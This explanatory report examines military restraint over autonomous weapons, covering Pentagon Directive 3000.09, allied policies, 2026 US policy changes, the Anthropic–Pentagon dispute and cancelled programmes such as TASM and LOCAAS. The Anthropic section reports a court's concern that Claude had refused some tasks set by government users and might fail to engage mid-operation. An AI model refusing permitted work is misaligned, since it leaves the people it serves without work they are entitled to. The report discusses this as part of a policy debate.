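# Military AI systems that states have held back from, and whether their rivals would build them anyway

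## What it means for a state to hold back from a military AI system

In the early 1980s the US Navy fielded the Tomahawk Anti-Ship Missile, a cruise missile that could search a stretch of sea for an enemy ship without further help from the crew that fired it. The Navy never used the missile in combat and withdrew it in the 1990s. The United States has held back from other weapons of this kind, and some nuclear powers have ruled out letting a machine decide to launch nuclear weapons. Critics often argue that such decisions achieve nothing because China or Russia will build the weapon anyway.

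In this report, restraint means a state's decision not to develop, field or use a weapon that it could have had. A state has not shown restraint if it lacks the engineers or money to build the weapon, or if it drops a design because it does not work.

### Autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons

No definition of an autonomous weapon is generally accepted, but most discussions start from the American one. The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) defines it as a weapon that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only individual targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected. A specific group could be a particular formation of enemy tanks, but not every tank of a given model.

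*The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (2026), published in the online law journal Just Security, gives a case where the wording leaves the line unclear. A brigade sends a swarm of drones against a tank formation that scouts spotted twenty minutes earlier, but the tanks scatter to find cover before the drones arrive. If the drones then search the area for individual tanks, it is unclear whether they are still attacking the group that the commander chose.

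Soldiers and diplomats also describe a person's role in relation to the "loop", the cycle of finding a target, deciding and firing. With a person in the loop, somebody must approve each attack. A fighter pilot who picks out an enemy aircraft on radar and fires a homing missile at it is in the loop, even if the missile cannot be called back, because the pilot chose that aircraft. With a person on the loop, the weapon finds and attacks targets by itself while an operator watches and can stop it. The Phalanx, a rapid-firing gun that protects warships, can work this way. Michael Horowitz, a political scientist who oversaw the rewriting of the Pentagon's rules on autonomy, told Schneider in *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth* (2026) that when too many missiles are coming in for the crew to handle, an operator switches on an algorithm that aims and fires. With the person out of the loop,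 nobody has any part once the weapon is running. The Israeli Harpy flies a search pattern over a wide area until it detects an enemy radar, then dives into it. Expendable weapons that circle an area, look for a target and crash into it are called loitering munitions, and with many of them an operator still picks the target.

Weapons with a person on the loop are common. *An Introduction to Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Scharre and Horowitz, 2015) counted at least 30 states that had or were developing them, all to defend bases, ships and vehicles against attacks too fast for a human to respond to. The American definition counts these defences as autonomous weapons, so almost no major military could honestly claim to reject all autonomous weapons. The debate is mostly about offensive weapons. *Mapping the Development of Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Boulanin and Verbruggen, 2017), a survey from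 the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, found that loitering weapons were the only offensive type known to be able to find and attack targets by themselves.

Whether a weapon is autonomous depends on how much area and time it has to search, not on how intelligent it is. Scharre and Horowitz compare the Harpy, a loitering munition, with the HARM, an American missile that also homes in on radars. The HARM has a range of 90 kilometres and flies at over 1,200 kilometres an hour, so it is in the air for about four and a half minutes. A pilot who fires it without knowing of a radar to aim at has almost certainly wasted it. The Harpy can cover 500 kilometres at a top speed of 185 kilometres an hour, so it can stay in the air for at least 2.7 hours, some 36 times as long. Its crew needs only to suspect that a radar will switch on somewhere in the area. The sensor and software on a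 loitering munition need be no more sophisticated than those on a homing missile.

A weapon can become more intelligent without becoming more autonomous. An anti-tank missile that uses better recognition software to make sure it hits the tank the gunner chose is still semi-autonomous. A land mine runs on a crude mechanical switch with nobody in the loop, though the debate usually leaves mines out because they don't move. Intelligence does affect how well an autonomous weapon performs. Boulanin and Verbruggen found that target recognition got rapidly worse in cluttered surroundings and bad weather, and Horowitz describes newer loitering munitions that could use a trained image classifier to look for one type of tank. But a state that already makes good guided missiles can turn one into an autonomous weapon by adding fuel, widening the search area or removing an approval step. For such a state,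 holding back is largely a decision about what it permits its weapons to do, which is one reason outsiders have trouble checking it.

### Four forms of restraint

A government can cancel a programme or withdraw a weapon already in service. The clearest American case is the Low-Cost Autonomous Attack System, or LOCAAS, a small loitering munition for finding hidden missile launchers. According to Work (2021), in *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities*, it passed its tests, but Pentagon leaders never fielded it because they thought the risk of hitting the wrong target was too high, especially in wider or longer searches. Robert Work, who was later deputy secretary of defence, offers the case as proof of American caution, so he has some interest in attributing the decision to risk alone. Even he mentions that a data link to an operator could have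 solved the problem, though it would have cost more and created new weaknesses for an enemy to attack. Money and military usefulness usually affect such decisions too, and a cancellation is evidence of restraint only to the extent that risk drove it.

A military can also field a weapon and choose not to use all of its capabilities. Anduril, an American arms company, markets its Altius drones as able to carry out a whole mission with an operator on the loop. But according to Just Security, the company's chief executive said in 2023 that the operator still makes the final decision on each attack. In that case, an autonomous weapon is being used as a semi-autonomous one by choice. Reversing that choice might take only an order and a change of settings.

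Declared policy is what a government says it will or will not build or do, such as Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's rules on autonomy in weapons. A policy covers a whole class of weapons, but it binds only the government that issued it, and a later government can rewrite it without other states' consent.

A legal ban binds several states and is the hardest form of restraint to reverse. None exists for autonomous weapons, which states have discussed since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty with 128 parties that decide by consensus. Just Security attributes the slow progress partly to disagreement about what counts as an autonomous weapon.

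These forms of restraint differ in how much a rival can learn from them. A rival can easily read a published policy but will find it hard to trust. A cancelled programme may show up in the budget if the country publishes one. But a rival cannot tell by looking at a drone whether the military keeps it under tight control.

States hold back from particular weapons, or particular uses of them, while they spend heavily on other military AI. For example, on 30 September 2026 the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to supply autonomous and robotic systems across the armed forces, as The Straits Times reported in *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities*.

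### What states are afraid of

Hitting the wrong target is the most familiar danger. In the opening phase of the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the US Army's Patriot, a highly automated air defence system, shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F-18, according to the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank (CNAS 2017). People also misidentify targets. Work cites an analysis of the war in Afghanistan in which such errors accounted for about half of the civilian casualties that US forces caused, and people, not machines, made most of them. He thinks better recognition software would reduce these errors. The risk of hitting the wrong target is therefore an argument against autonomy only in jobs where the machine does worse than a tired operator.

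Loss of control is a different worry, because it concerns what happens after the first mistake. Scharre (2016), in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, measures it by "damage potential", the harm a system can do from when it starts to go wrong until a person can correct it. That harm depends on the task, the surroundings and the length of the delay. A semi-autonomous weapon waits for approval after each attack, so a person can notice a fault and stop the next one. An autonomous weapon with the same fault could go on attacking until it runs out of ammunition. If every weapon of the type has the same software, they may all fail together because of a bug, a hacker or an enemy who has learned to fool them. Scharre grants that the machine may well outperform a person under normal conditions. He worries about rare failures, which testing can make less likely but which he thinks cannot be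 eliminated in complex systems.

Either of these can lead to accidental escalation. If a weapon fires on a foreign aircraft during a crisis, the other side sees an attack and cannot tell that nobody ordered it. The extreme case is an automatic retaliation system, often called a "dead hand", which would launch a nuclear counterstrike with little or no human decision.

Unlawful killing is different from error, since a weapon can work exactly as its makers intended and still kill unlawfully. The laws of war require attackers to distinguish military targets from civilians and to hold back when the expected civilian harm is excessive. Horowitz points out that a missile that homes in on radars will do so even if the radar is on the roof of a school or a hospital. He concludes that the legal duty rests on the person who launches the weapon, as it would with a bow and arrow. Opponents of autonomous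 weapons doubt that anyone can fulfill that duty without knowing what the weapon will attack.

A state's reason for holding back from a system affects what its rivals are likely to do. A weapon that shoots down its owner's aircraft or slips out of control is as much a problem for Russia or China as for the United States. Escalation endangers both sides. Unlawful killing mainly harms other people, so a government that cares little about them has less reason to hold back.

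### What a rival may do, and why it is hard to find out

A rival that learns of another state's restraint may hold back as well, because it fears the same failures or because the threat it was arming against has shrunk. It may instead build the kind of system the other state gave up, which this report calls matching. Or it may have been building that system all along. The United States retired its encapsulated torpedo mines, which lie in wait underwater and release a homing torpedo when a vessel passes. Russia and China still had such a mine in service in 2015, according to Scharre and Horowitz.

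A rival may instead exploit a state's restraint without building the weapon itself. A state that insists on human approval for each attack generally needs a radio link to the weapon, and jamming can cut that link. Russian jamming has done this in Ukraine, and Horowitz describes Ukrainian drones that can now finish an attack by themselves if the link drops in the last kilometre. A rival could also exploit the time that human approval takes. According to *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Crises* (2018), shrinking reaction times threaten to turn the people who approve or supervise attacks into liabilities.

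"They would build it anyway" is therefore a claim about two situations, and only one of them ever happens. The possibilities, leaving aside indirect responses such as jamming, are these:

| If the first state builds, the rival | If the first state holds back, the rival | Effect of holding back |
|---|---|---|
| builds | builds | None: the rival would build it anyway |
| builds | holds back | Neither side has the weapon |
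| holds back | builds | Only the rival has the weapon |
| holds back | holds back | None: the rival did not want it |

If one state holds back and its rival then builds, the rival may have planned to build anyway or may have seen an opening, and the sequence of events alone does not show which. If neither builds, restraint may have worked, or the rival may never have been interested. Timing helps a little, since a programme that began before the other state's decision cannot be a reaction to it. But rivals also respond to much else. Boulanin and Verbruggen thought American plans to make autonomy a cornerstone of military strategy seemed to have "triggered reactions" from Russia and China. If they are right, a Chinese drone programme may be a response to everything the United States did build, and the cancellation of one munition would have little effect on it.

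Secrecy makes the one visible situation unclear as well. Much of what outsiders know about Russia's weapons in Ukraine comes from its opponent. For example, Ukrainian intelligence is the source of the claim that the V2U, a loitering munition Russia deployed in February 2025, is autonomous. Manufacturers are not much more reliable, since, according to Just Security, they describe their products in whatever terms win contracts.

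Autonomy is also hard to observe because it consists mainly of software. Satellites can count missile silos, but they cannot show whether a drone waits for an operator's approval before it attacks. Such disputes arise even over publicly known weapons. Sources disagree on whether a sentry gun from South Korea, a close American ally, can fire without a person's approval. Some analysts concluded from a 2021 UN report that the Turkish Kargu-2 drone had attacked retreating fighters in Libya autonomously, which its manufacturer disputes. If analysts cannot settle what a weapon did after it was used, verification, meaning outside checks on whether a state is keeping a promise, will be harder still.

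The remaining evidence is indirect and varied. Published rules and programme histories show what states gave up and sometimes why, and diplomatic records show what they were willing to promise. Weapons seen in the field or on parade give some idea of what rivals have built, but seldom why. Older weapons such as poison gas have a longer history, which makes rivals' responses easier to trace, but they differ from software in important ways. Researchers use formal models to work out what a calculating rival would do under stated assumptions, and surveys and war games to record how people choose when nothing is at stake.

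## What American and allied rules forbid

The United States has neither given up autonomous weapons nor promised to keep a person in the loop. The main American rule, Directive 3000.09, sets out how the armed forces must design, test and approve such weapons. When the Department of Defense revised it in January 2023, Horowitz told reporters that it "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system" (Breaking Defense, 2023).

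Even specialists get the directive wrong. *Speed Over Caution* (2026), by the staff of Small Wars Journal, says a new version might keep "human-in-the-loop requirements for lethal systems", but the directive has no such requirements. Pentagon statements add to the confusion. According to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, an official told Bloomberg in 2026 that a human is "always in the loop for critical operational decisions" and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets by itself. That may be true of the department's newer AI software, but it is not true of the Phalanx, which can fire without a person's approval.

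### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The department first issued the directive in November 2012. Its central requirement is that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Scharre (2023), in *Noteworthy*, notes that the 2023 revision kept this phrase. He led the group that drafted the original, and he thinks changing the phrase would have been very significant, because American diplomats had based their position at the United Nations on it.

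The directive does not define "appropriate". On a natural reading, a person can exercise the judgment at launch. A commander who sends a loitering munition into an area where he has good reason to expect only enemy tanks has arguably met the standard, even if he never sees the tank it hits. Horowitz also told Schneider that the directive covers only how the military develops and fields weapons. The laws of war and separate Pentagon guidance govern a commander's decision to use one.

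Other requirements are firmer. An autonomous weapon must finish its attack within a period and an area that fit the commander's intentions, or else break off or ask an operator. The 2012 text limited only the time. Scharre takes the added limit on area to mean that the department cannot field a weapon that roams without bounds, which is the closest the directive comes to a ban. But the directive sets no limit in hours or kilometres, so a munition that searches a large area for half a day could still comply if the commander wanted it to. The weapon must also pass realistic tests against an enemy who adapts to it. In 2012 those tests had to "ensure" that it would work as expected, but since 2023 they have had to provide "sufficient confidence", which Scharre calls a softer requirement.

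Many autonomous weapons also need approval from senior officials before formal development and again before entering service. The first approval must come from the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's second-highest military officer. They check that the design leaves room for human judgment, takes account of risks to people and objects that are not targets, and comes with a test plan and a preliminary legal review. For the second approval, the under secretary for acquisition replaces the one for research, and the three review the test results, the operators' training and whether engineers can quickly reprogram a weapon that doesn't behave as intended. If the military later makes a substantial change to an approved weapon's algorithms, targets or surroundings, the weapon needs another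 review.

Which weapons need this review depends mainly on what they attack and whether an operator can stop them:

| Weapon | Senior review? |
|---|---|
| Homing missile fired at a target that a person chose | No |
| Supervised gun that defends a base or crewed ship against incoming missiles | No |
| Supervised gun that defends an uncrewed ship or vehicle against other machines | No |
| Non-lethal system, such as some jammers, that acts on equipment by itself | No |
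| Loitering munition that finds and attacks tanks by itself | Yes |
| Autonomous weapon that selects people as targets | Yes |
| Mines and cyber weapons | Outside the directive |

American policy therefore permits an autonomous weapon that seeks out and attacks people, provided the senior officials approve it. The 2023 revision also widened the exemptions. Previously, a supervised defensive weapon was exempt only if it was in the same place as people who could shut it down by hand if it malfunctioned. Now an operator can supervise it over a network, and the military can mount it on an uncrewed ship without special approval. But the revision also requires the review for weapons with both autonomous and semi-autonomous modes, which matters for drones like Anduril's Altius.

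In cases of "urgent military need", any of the senior officials involved in the review can ask the deputy secretary of defence to waive both approvals. The testing rules and the legal review, which are set out in other parts of the directive, still apply. But the directive doesn't define urgent need or specify when a waiver expires.

It also does not require the department to publish what it has reviewed, approved, refused or waived, and there seems to be no public count of any of these. Outsiders have to rely on people who worked on the process, such as Horowitz, who finds it hard to imagine a weapon run by a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, passing the review. He may well be right, but his own office rewrote the procedure. The text by itself is weak evidence of restraint, because it would read the same if officials had approved every weapon. A foreign government can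 learn from it which questions American officials are supposed to ask, but little about how often they reject a weapon.

### Britain, France, Germany and Japan

Several American allies have gone further in words. Each renounced something, but defined it so narrowly that few real weapons qualify.

British military doctrine in 2017 ruled out armed autonomous aircraft. It also defined an autonomous system as one that could understand "higher-level intent and direction", which no weapon could then do. A House of Lords committee complained the next year that this was out of step with other governments' definitions. In June 2022 the Ministry of Defence adopted a standard closer to the American one. Its policy paper *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible* requires "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets, and setting the weapon's limits in advance can count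 as involvement. This policy may be loosening too. The Financial Times learned that Britain might let AI choose targets in war, according to one line, without details, in the Russian news item *Bloomberg узнал о внедрении Пентагоном ИИ при выборе военных целей* (72news.ru).

In April 2019 Florence Parly, then the French armed forces minister, refused to let a fully autonomous machine make life-and-death decisions. Two years later her ministry's ethics committee advised France to renounce "fully" autonomous lethal weapons, by which it meant weapons that could change their own rules of operation. It accepted "partially" autonomous weapons under certain conditions.

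In 2018 and 2021, Germany's governing parties rejected autonomous weapons beyond human control in their coalition agreements, the programmes they sign when they take office. The 2021 agreement was narrower, covering only lethal weapons *completely* beyond human control. These agreements last only as long as the coalition, and the 2021 coalition collapsed in 2024.

Japan told the United Nations in 2024 that it had no plans to develop fully autonomous lethal weapons. In June 2025, its defence ministry issued guidelines for screening research on AI-equipped weapons.

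Under American rules, a loitering munition that searches a set area and attacks the first tank it recognises is an autonomous weapon, and three senior officials must approve it twice. France could call the same munition partially autonomous, and a German minister could argue that it was never completely beyond human control, since a soldier chose the area. France and Germany, whose commitments are more strongly worded, could therefore buy it without breaking them. A rival would learn more about what these states have given up from their definitions than from their promises.

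### How Washington began to loosen its rules in 2026

On 9 January 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered his department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, to become an "AI-first" force. His memorandum (Department of War, 2026) gave officials 180 days to put the words "any lawful use" into every contract for AI services, which would stop suppliers from forbidding particular military uses. No American law bans autonomous weapons, so lawful uses include them. Hegseth also wrote that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", meaning AI that does not quite do what its users intend. He set up a Barrier Removal Board, which meets monthly and can waive non-statutory requirements. Directive 3000.09 is a departmental policy, so on a plain reading the board could waive parts of it too.

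In April the Joint Staff revised its targeting doctrine, the official guidance on how American forces choose what to fire at. Bloomberg uncovered the change, which the Joint Staff had not published. According to Bloomberg's account, carried by NDTV, the new text describes future systems that start actions themselves while people monitor them. It adds that adversaries' advances in AI "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems".

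President Trump's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), signed on 5 June, then gave the defence secretary 90 days to update Directive 3000.09 itself and required him to review it every year. The deadline passed on 3 September. No new version seems to have been published by early December, although the department may have issued one without making it public, as it did with the targeting doctrine.

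It is unclear how much the rewrite will loosen the rules. The memorandum calls for AI that is reliable and controllable and keeps commanders accountable, but it also orders agencies to remove "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". Ruben Gallego, a Democratic senator, wrote to Hegseth a week later to object to the pace. He warned that hastily fielded weapons could kill American or allied troops, and that an enemy might trick such a weapon into an accident so that the host country would expel American forces (Office of Senator Gallego, 2026). If he is right, a rival could exploit a loose American rule without building such a weapon itself.

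The memorandum and the doctrine both cite rivals' conduct to justify looser rules. According to the memorandum, competitors deploy autonomous technology "with little regard for appropriate human oversight". It doesn't name these competitors or give evidence. The claim may be true, but it has the same weakness as "they would build it anyway", because it treats rivals' conduct as fixed. Chinese or Russian planners could cite the American documents to make the same case at home.

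Congress is moving in a somewhat different direction. On 10 June the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft of the annual defence bill with its own rules for autonomous weapons (Liang, 2026, *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*). Operators would have to be able to supervise a weapon and stop it. The weapon would have to record the data and logic behind its choice of targets, and the department would log failures and near misses. The bill would also bar AI from any decision to launch a nuclear weapon. But the committee did not reject autonomous weapons, and it urged the department to "maximize uses" of the technology.

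The most important change would be to write the directive's review process into law, because a defence secretary can rewrite a directive and the Barrier Removal Board can waive one, but neither can set aside a statute. The House version leaves far more to the Pentagon, because it requires only an update of the directive that covers many of the same issues, and sets this out in less detail.

Neither version had become law by mid-November, and Congress still had to negotiate and pass a joint text, according to Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026). The Democrats won both chambers in the 3 November elections and will take control in January 2027. Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026) notes that Jack Reed, who co-wrote the bill behind the Senate's rules, is in line to chair the committee. The proposal could therefore return even if this year's bill drops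 it.

The administration is also building an organisation to promote these weapons. Hegseth wants the Autonomous Warfare Command that he announced in September to begin work by 1 October 2027. A memo of 30 November set 7 January as the deadline for sending the president a nominee to lead it (Vincent 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). The president can create the command himself, but its commander needs Senate confirmation and its planned powers over budgets and purchasing may need legislation (National Law Review, *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*). The Senate bill would authorise a similar command, but the House bill would not. By early December, Defense Daily described support in Congress as "tenuous" (*Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous*).

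The command would give a four-star general or admiral the job of getting autonomous weapons into service fast, though it would not by itself change which weapons need senior approval. The directive's reviewers have not had an opponent of that rank with a stake in every case.

### Anthropic's refusal

The sharpest American dispute over autonomous weapons in 2026 was between the Pentagon and Anthropic, the company that makes the large language model Claude. The Pentagon used Claude for intelligence analysis and operational planning, among other things, and in September 2025 it asked for the right to use the model for "all lawful uses". According to Anthropic's later court petition, reported in The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, the company responded by dropping all its restrictions except those on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous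 warfare.

Anthropic objected to mass surveillance on principle, but on fully autonomous weapons it asked only for a delay. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, its chief executive wrote that such weapons "may prove critical for our national defense", but that current AI was too unreliable to run them (Amodei, 2026). He wrote that the Pentagon had not accepted his offer to work with it on reliability, and he did not specify how reliable the AI would have to become.

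Horowitz thought this position was reasonable and the dispute unnecessary, because as far as he knew, the Pentagon was not trying to build weapons around language models. He also complained that nobody knows what "fully autonomous weapons" means. Amodei's definition, weapons that "take humans out of the loop entirely", might leave out supervised guns like the Phalanx, which the directive's definition covers.

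The Pentagon's case was partly about who gets to decide. SecurityWeek's *Pentagon’s Chief Tech Officer Says He Clashed With AI Company Anthropic* quotes Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, as wanting a supplier who wouldn't "wig out in the middle". The directive requires approval from three officials, including Michael, before an autonomous weapon enters development, so Anthropic's terms would have added a company's veto to his own. Claude was then the only AI model cleared for classified work, and Michael told Hegseth that the department had no alternative if a safeguard stopped it in the middle of a fight, according to Fortune (2026).

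Michael also cited the threat from China. In his example, the United States has 90 seconds to respond to a Chinese hypersonic missile, too little time for a person to tell what they are aiming at. He said Anthropic offered exceptions for that case and for drone swarms, but he turned down this approach because he could not predict every use over the next 20 years. Anthropic disputes parts of his version. He also asked who could object to a laser that shoots down drones over a base full of sleeping soldiers. The directive already exempts such a weapon from senior review if an operator can stop it.

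The missile example is about speed, and would hold even if China had no autonomous weapons, because any fast missile leaves little time to respond. Amodei also invoked China, writing that Anthropic had given up several hundred million dollars in revenue to keep Claude from firms linked to the Chinese Communist Party. In these statements the two men agreed that China was a threat, but neither discussed whether American restraint would affect what China built.

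When the talks failed, Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply chain risk in March, a label previously associated with foreign adversaries. It barred defence contractors from using Claude in Pentagon work. Hegseth had used two laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts, and the courts disagreed. On 27 August Rita Lin, a federal judge in San Francisco, struck down one designation, finding that the administration had unlawfully punished the company for its views on AI safety. She also blocked Trump's government-wide ban on Anthropic, as Military Times' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reported.

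On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. According to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*, the majority found it reasonable to worry that a defence system relying on Claude might "fail to engage", because Claude had already refused some tasks set by government users. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress wrote the law against threats such as foreign sabotage, not against an American company that openly builds safety limits into its product. Anthropic asked for a rehearing in October. The full court had not ruled on the request by 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that it would probably grant one.

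Within months, the Pentagon could get advanced AI from other suppliers despite the refusal. Michael said in March that Google, OpenAI and xAI had accepted the Pentagon's terms. The newsletter writer garymarklevin, in *AI and the DoD*, later listed eight companies, including Microsoft, Amazon and Nvidia, with agreements to put their AI on classified networks for lawful operational use.

It is harder to say whether Anthropic's refusal kept any weapon from being built, because there is no public evidence that any of these companies has supplied a model for an autonomous weapon. Horowitz notes that an autonomous weapon usually has to work without a data link, so a model that runs only in a distant data centre cannot control it. The other companies replaced Anthropic as suppliers of general-purpose AI, and the use that Anthropic refused may not have existed yet.

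The case is some evidence that a company's rivals would build what it refuses to build, but it is poor evidence about states. The Pentagon was a single customer that could place the same order with another company and penalise the one that refused. When a state holds back from a weapon, no customer can take the order to China instead. The Chinese government decides for itself whether to build the weapon, and it may have its own reasons not to.

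## Autonomous weapons that were withdrawn or cancelled

Programme histories come closer than published rules to showing how often officials turn a weapon down, because they record what a military did with a weapon it had already paid to develop. But people who later describe such a decision tend to give only the reason that suits their argument. The timing of the decision and what the military bought instead help to tell the possible reasons apart.

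### The Tomahawk Anti-Ship Missile

In 1982 the US Navy put the Tomahawk Anti-Ship Missile (TASM) into service to counter the growing Soviet fleet. The missile could hit ships about 460 kilometres away, far beyond the range of the launching ship's own sensors, so a helicopter or patrol aircraft usually had to find the target. According to *Tomahawk Part 2* (2020), a post on the naval history blog Naval Gazing, the Navy also built computers that merged reports from satellites, aircraft and radio direction-finders, then estimated where each ship had gone since the last sighting. Such reports took several hours to reach a ship that could fire in the early 1970s, but usually less than an hour in the finished system.

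The Tomahawk Anti-Ship Missile (TASM) flew at about 880 kilometres an hour, according to *Raytheon (General Dynamics) AGM/BGM/RGM/UGM-109 Tomahawk*, an entry in an online missile directory, so a flight to its full range took about half an hour. In that time a warship travelling at 30 knots could move 29 kilometres in any direction. If the sighting was already an hour old at launch, the ship could be 85 kilometres from its last known position when the missile arrived. That extra hour would increase the area of uncertainty, the naval term for the zone where the target might be, from about 2,600 square kilometres to more than 22,000.

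The designers responded by making the missile search for its target. The crew fired it in the general direction of the target, and some distance short of the expected position it began to weave from side to side. A receiver picked up radar signals from enemy ships, and the missile's own radar then locked on to a ship. The search used enough fuel to cut the useful range from about 830 kilometres to 460.

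It also brought the missile close to other ships. TASM's radar could detect a ship but could not reliably distinguish a warship from a merchant vessel. Crews could set the receiver to look for the target's type of radar, but this helped only if the target had its radar switched on. Naval Gazing describes a 1980s simulation in which the Navy fired 139 missiles. The Navy had wanted 90% to hit the intended target, but only 17 did. Another 53 hit other enemy ships, 8 hit neutral ships, and the remaining 61 presumably hit nothing.

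In *Army of None*, Scharre asked Bryan McGrath, a retired officer who had trained on TASM in the 1980s, why the Navy gave it up. McGrath described a "lack of confidence in how the targeting picture would change" during the missile's flight. In an all-out war with the Soviet Navy, commanders might have accepted the risk of sinking a merchant ship. In anything less they were unlikely to approve a launch, and McGrath called TASM "a weapon we just didn't want to fire". He would also want to know that a target was in the area before firing, because missiles were expensive, he had few of them and he might have to fight again the next day.

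Both reasons explain why officers were reluctant to fire TASM, but not why the Navy withdrew it when it did. The targeting problem existed from the start, yet the Navy kept the missile for 12 years. It took the last ones off its warships in 1994, according to the Washington think tank CSIS, and later converted them to another version of the Tomahawk. By 1994 the Soviet Union had collapsed, and the land-attack Tomahawk had proved itself against Iraq. The U.S. Naval Institute, in a 2016 history of the missile, blames the difficulty of identifying and targeting ships at such distances. Naval Gazing puts more weight on the end of the Cold War, which fits the dates better. Fear of hitting the wrong ship seems to have limited how the Navy would have used TASM, but the Navy retired it mainly because it no longer had a Soviet fleet to fight.

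The Soviet Navy solved the same targeting problem by sending aircraft to spot American ships and pass new positions to its missiles in flight over a data link. American submarines could not do this because their doctrine put stealth first, and radio contact could give them away. In this case the United States, not its rival, relied on a missile to find its own target.

### Tacit Rainbow and the Harpy

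Radars are the easiest targets for an autonomous weapon because it can detect their transmissions. Fear of error should therefore have been weakest about Tacit Rainbow, an American loitering munition for attacking air defence radars. In the Vietnam War, North Vietnamese crews had escaped radar-homing missiles by switching their radars off. Tacit Rainbow could keep patrolling until the radar came back on and then attack, according to the National Museum of the U.S. Air Force's *Northrop AGM-136A Tacit Rainbow*.

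The Air Force signed a contract with Northrop to develop the missile in 1981, with a target cost of $110.9 million and a deadline of July 1983. In 1986, with the missile still unfinished, it capped its share of the bill at $372.2 million. Costs passed that limit in early 1989, and Northrop had to pay the rest. The Navy left the programme the same year. According to GAO's *Electronic Warfare* (1991), a report by Congress's auditors, the missile proved unreliable in tests, and the defence secretary cancelled it in December 1990.

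The Department of Defense Inspector General's *Audit of the Acquisition of the Tacit Rainbow Anti-Radiation Missile System* (1991) blames the programme's problems on bad management. The Air Force began full-scale development without clearly defining what it needed, and secrecy rules exempted the programme from the usual reviews until 1986. The audit does not mention any fear that the missile would attack the wrong target. It examined how the Air Force ran the programme, so it might not have recorded such a fear, but the problems it did record are enough to explain the cancellation. Tacit Rainbow is therefore not a case of restraint, although people often list it with weapons that were cancelled out of restraint.

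Israel succeeded in building a weapon for the same job, the Harpy, after using radar-homing missiles and decoy drones to great effect in Lebanon in 1982. Boulanin and Verbruggen found that the United States, Britain and Germany all started work on autonomous loitering weapons and cancelled them, which left Israel to dominate the market. Scharre lists Chile, China, India, South Korea and Turkey as buyers of the Harpy, and says China reportedly reverse-engineered its own variant.

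The Chinese copy is weak evidence that rivals would build these weapons anyway. China did buy a type of weapon that the Americans had abandoned, from a country friendly to the United States, and then reportedly made its own. But the Americans had abandoned Tacit Rainbow because it was late, expensive and unreliable, not out of restraint, and they could still attack radars from the air with the HARM.

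The sale also makes it hard to know what China would have done without help, because copying a finished weapon is much easier than inventing one. If Israel had refused to sell, China might have developed its own or decided it had better uses for its engineers. The case does show that restraint by one state achieves little if another state is willing to sell the weapon. It is weaker evidence of whether China would have built a loitering munition to hunt tanks or people, where mistakes are much more likely.

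Israel itself became more cautious about such targets. Its later Harop and Harpy NG have an autonomous mode and an operator-in-the-loop mode. According to Boulanin and Verbruggen, the autonomous mode seems to be only for attacks on radars, while operators prefer to stay in the loop for valuable targets such as armoured vehicles. Azerbaijan reportedly used the Harop this way against Armenian forces in April 2016.

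### LOCAAS

The Low-Cost Autonomous Attack System is the best American example of fear of error affecting a programme. It was meant to find and destroy several kinds of target by itself, including armoured vehicles, air defence missiles and mobile missile launchers. The launchers were especially hard to find. In the 1991 Gulf War, coalition pilots claimed to have destroyed about 100 Iraqi launchers, but researchers later could not confirm any. According to Barry Watts's 2007 history of guided weapons for CSBA, a Washington think tank, aircraft were to release many small munitions, each of which would search up to 50 square kilometres with a laser radar and compare the objects it found with a stored catalogue of targets.

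The main technical worry was false alarms. According to FAS's *LOCAAS Evolution Continued*, a slide from a programme briefing, searching a wide area would require advanced recognition algorithms to limit them. Lockheed Martin (2003), which made the weapon, announced that in a test it had found the right target among several "confuser" vehicles and photographed it with a camera fitted in place of the warhead. This was a single test reported by the manufacturer, but Watts also found the recognition software surprisingly successful. The expected price had risen from $33,000 to about $75,000 each for an order of 50,000, or $3.75 billion in all. Watts considered the unit price cheap compared with that of a cruise missile.

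The Air Force nevertheless insisted on a data link. Watts says it wanted a person to be able "to preclude the robot from running amok". Aviation Week's *LOCAAS named top priority, plans data link demo* reported that the weapon had become the Air Force's top armament development priority, but that its future might depend on putting a person in the loop. Lockheed Martin added a two-way satellite link, and Air & Space Forces Magazine later reported a successful test flight with an operator in the loop. Despite good tests, a low price and strong backing, the weapon had to change, mainly because of fear that it would make an error and nobody could stop it after launch.

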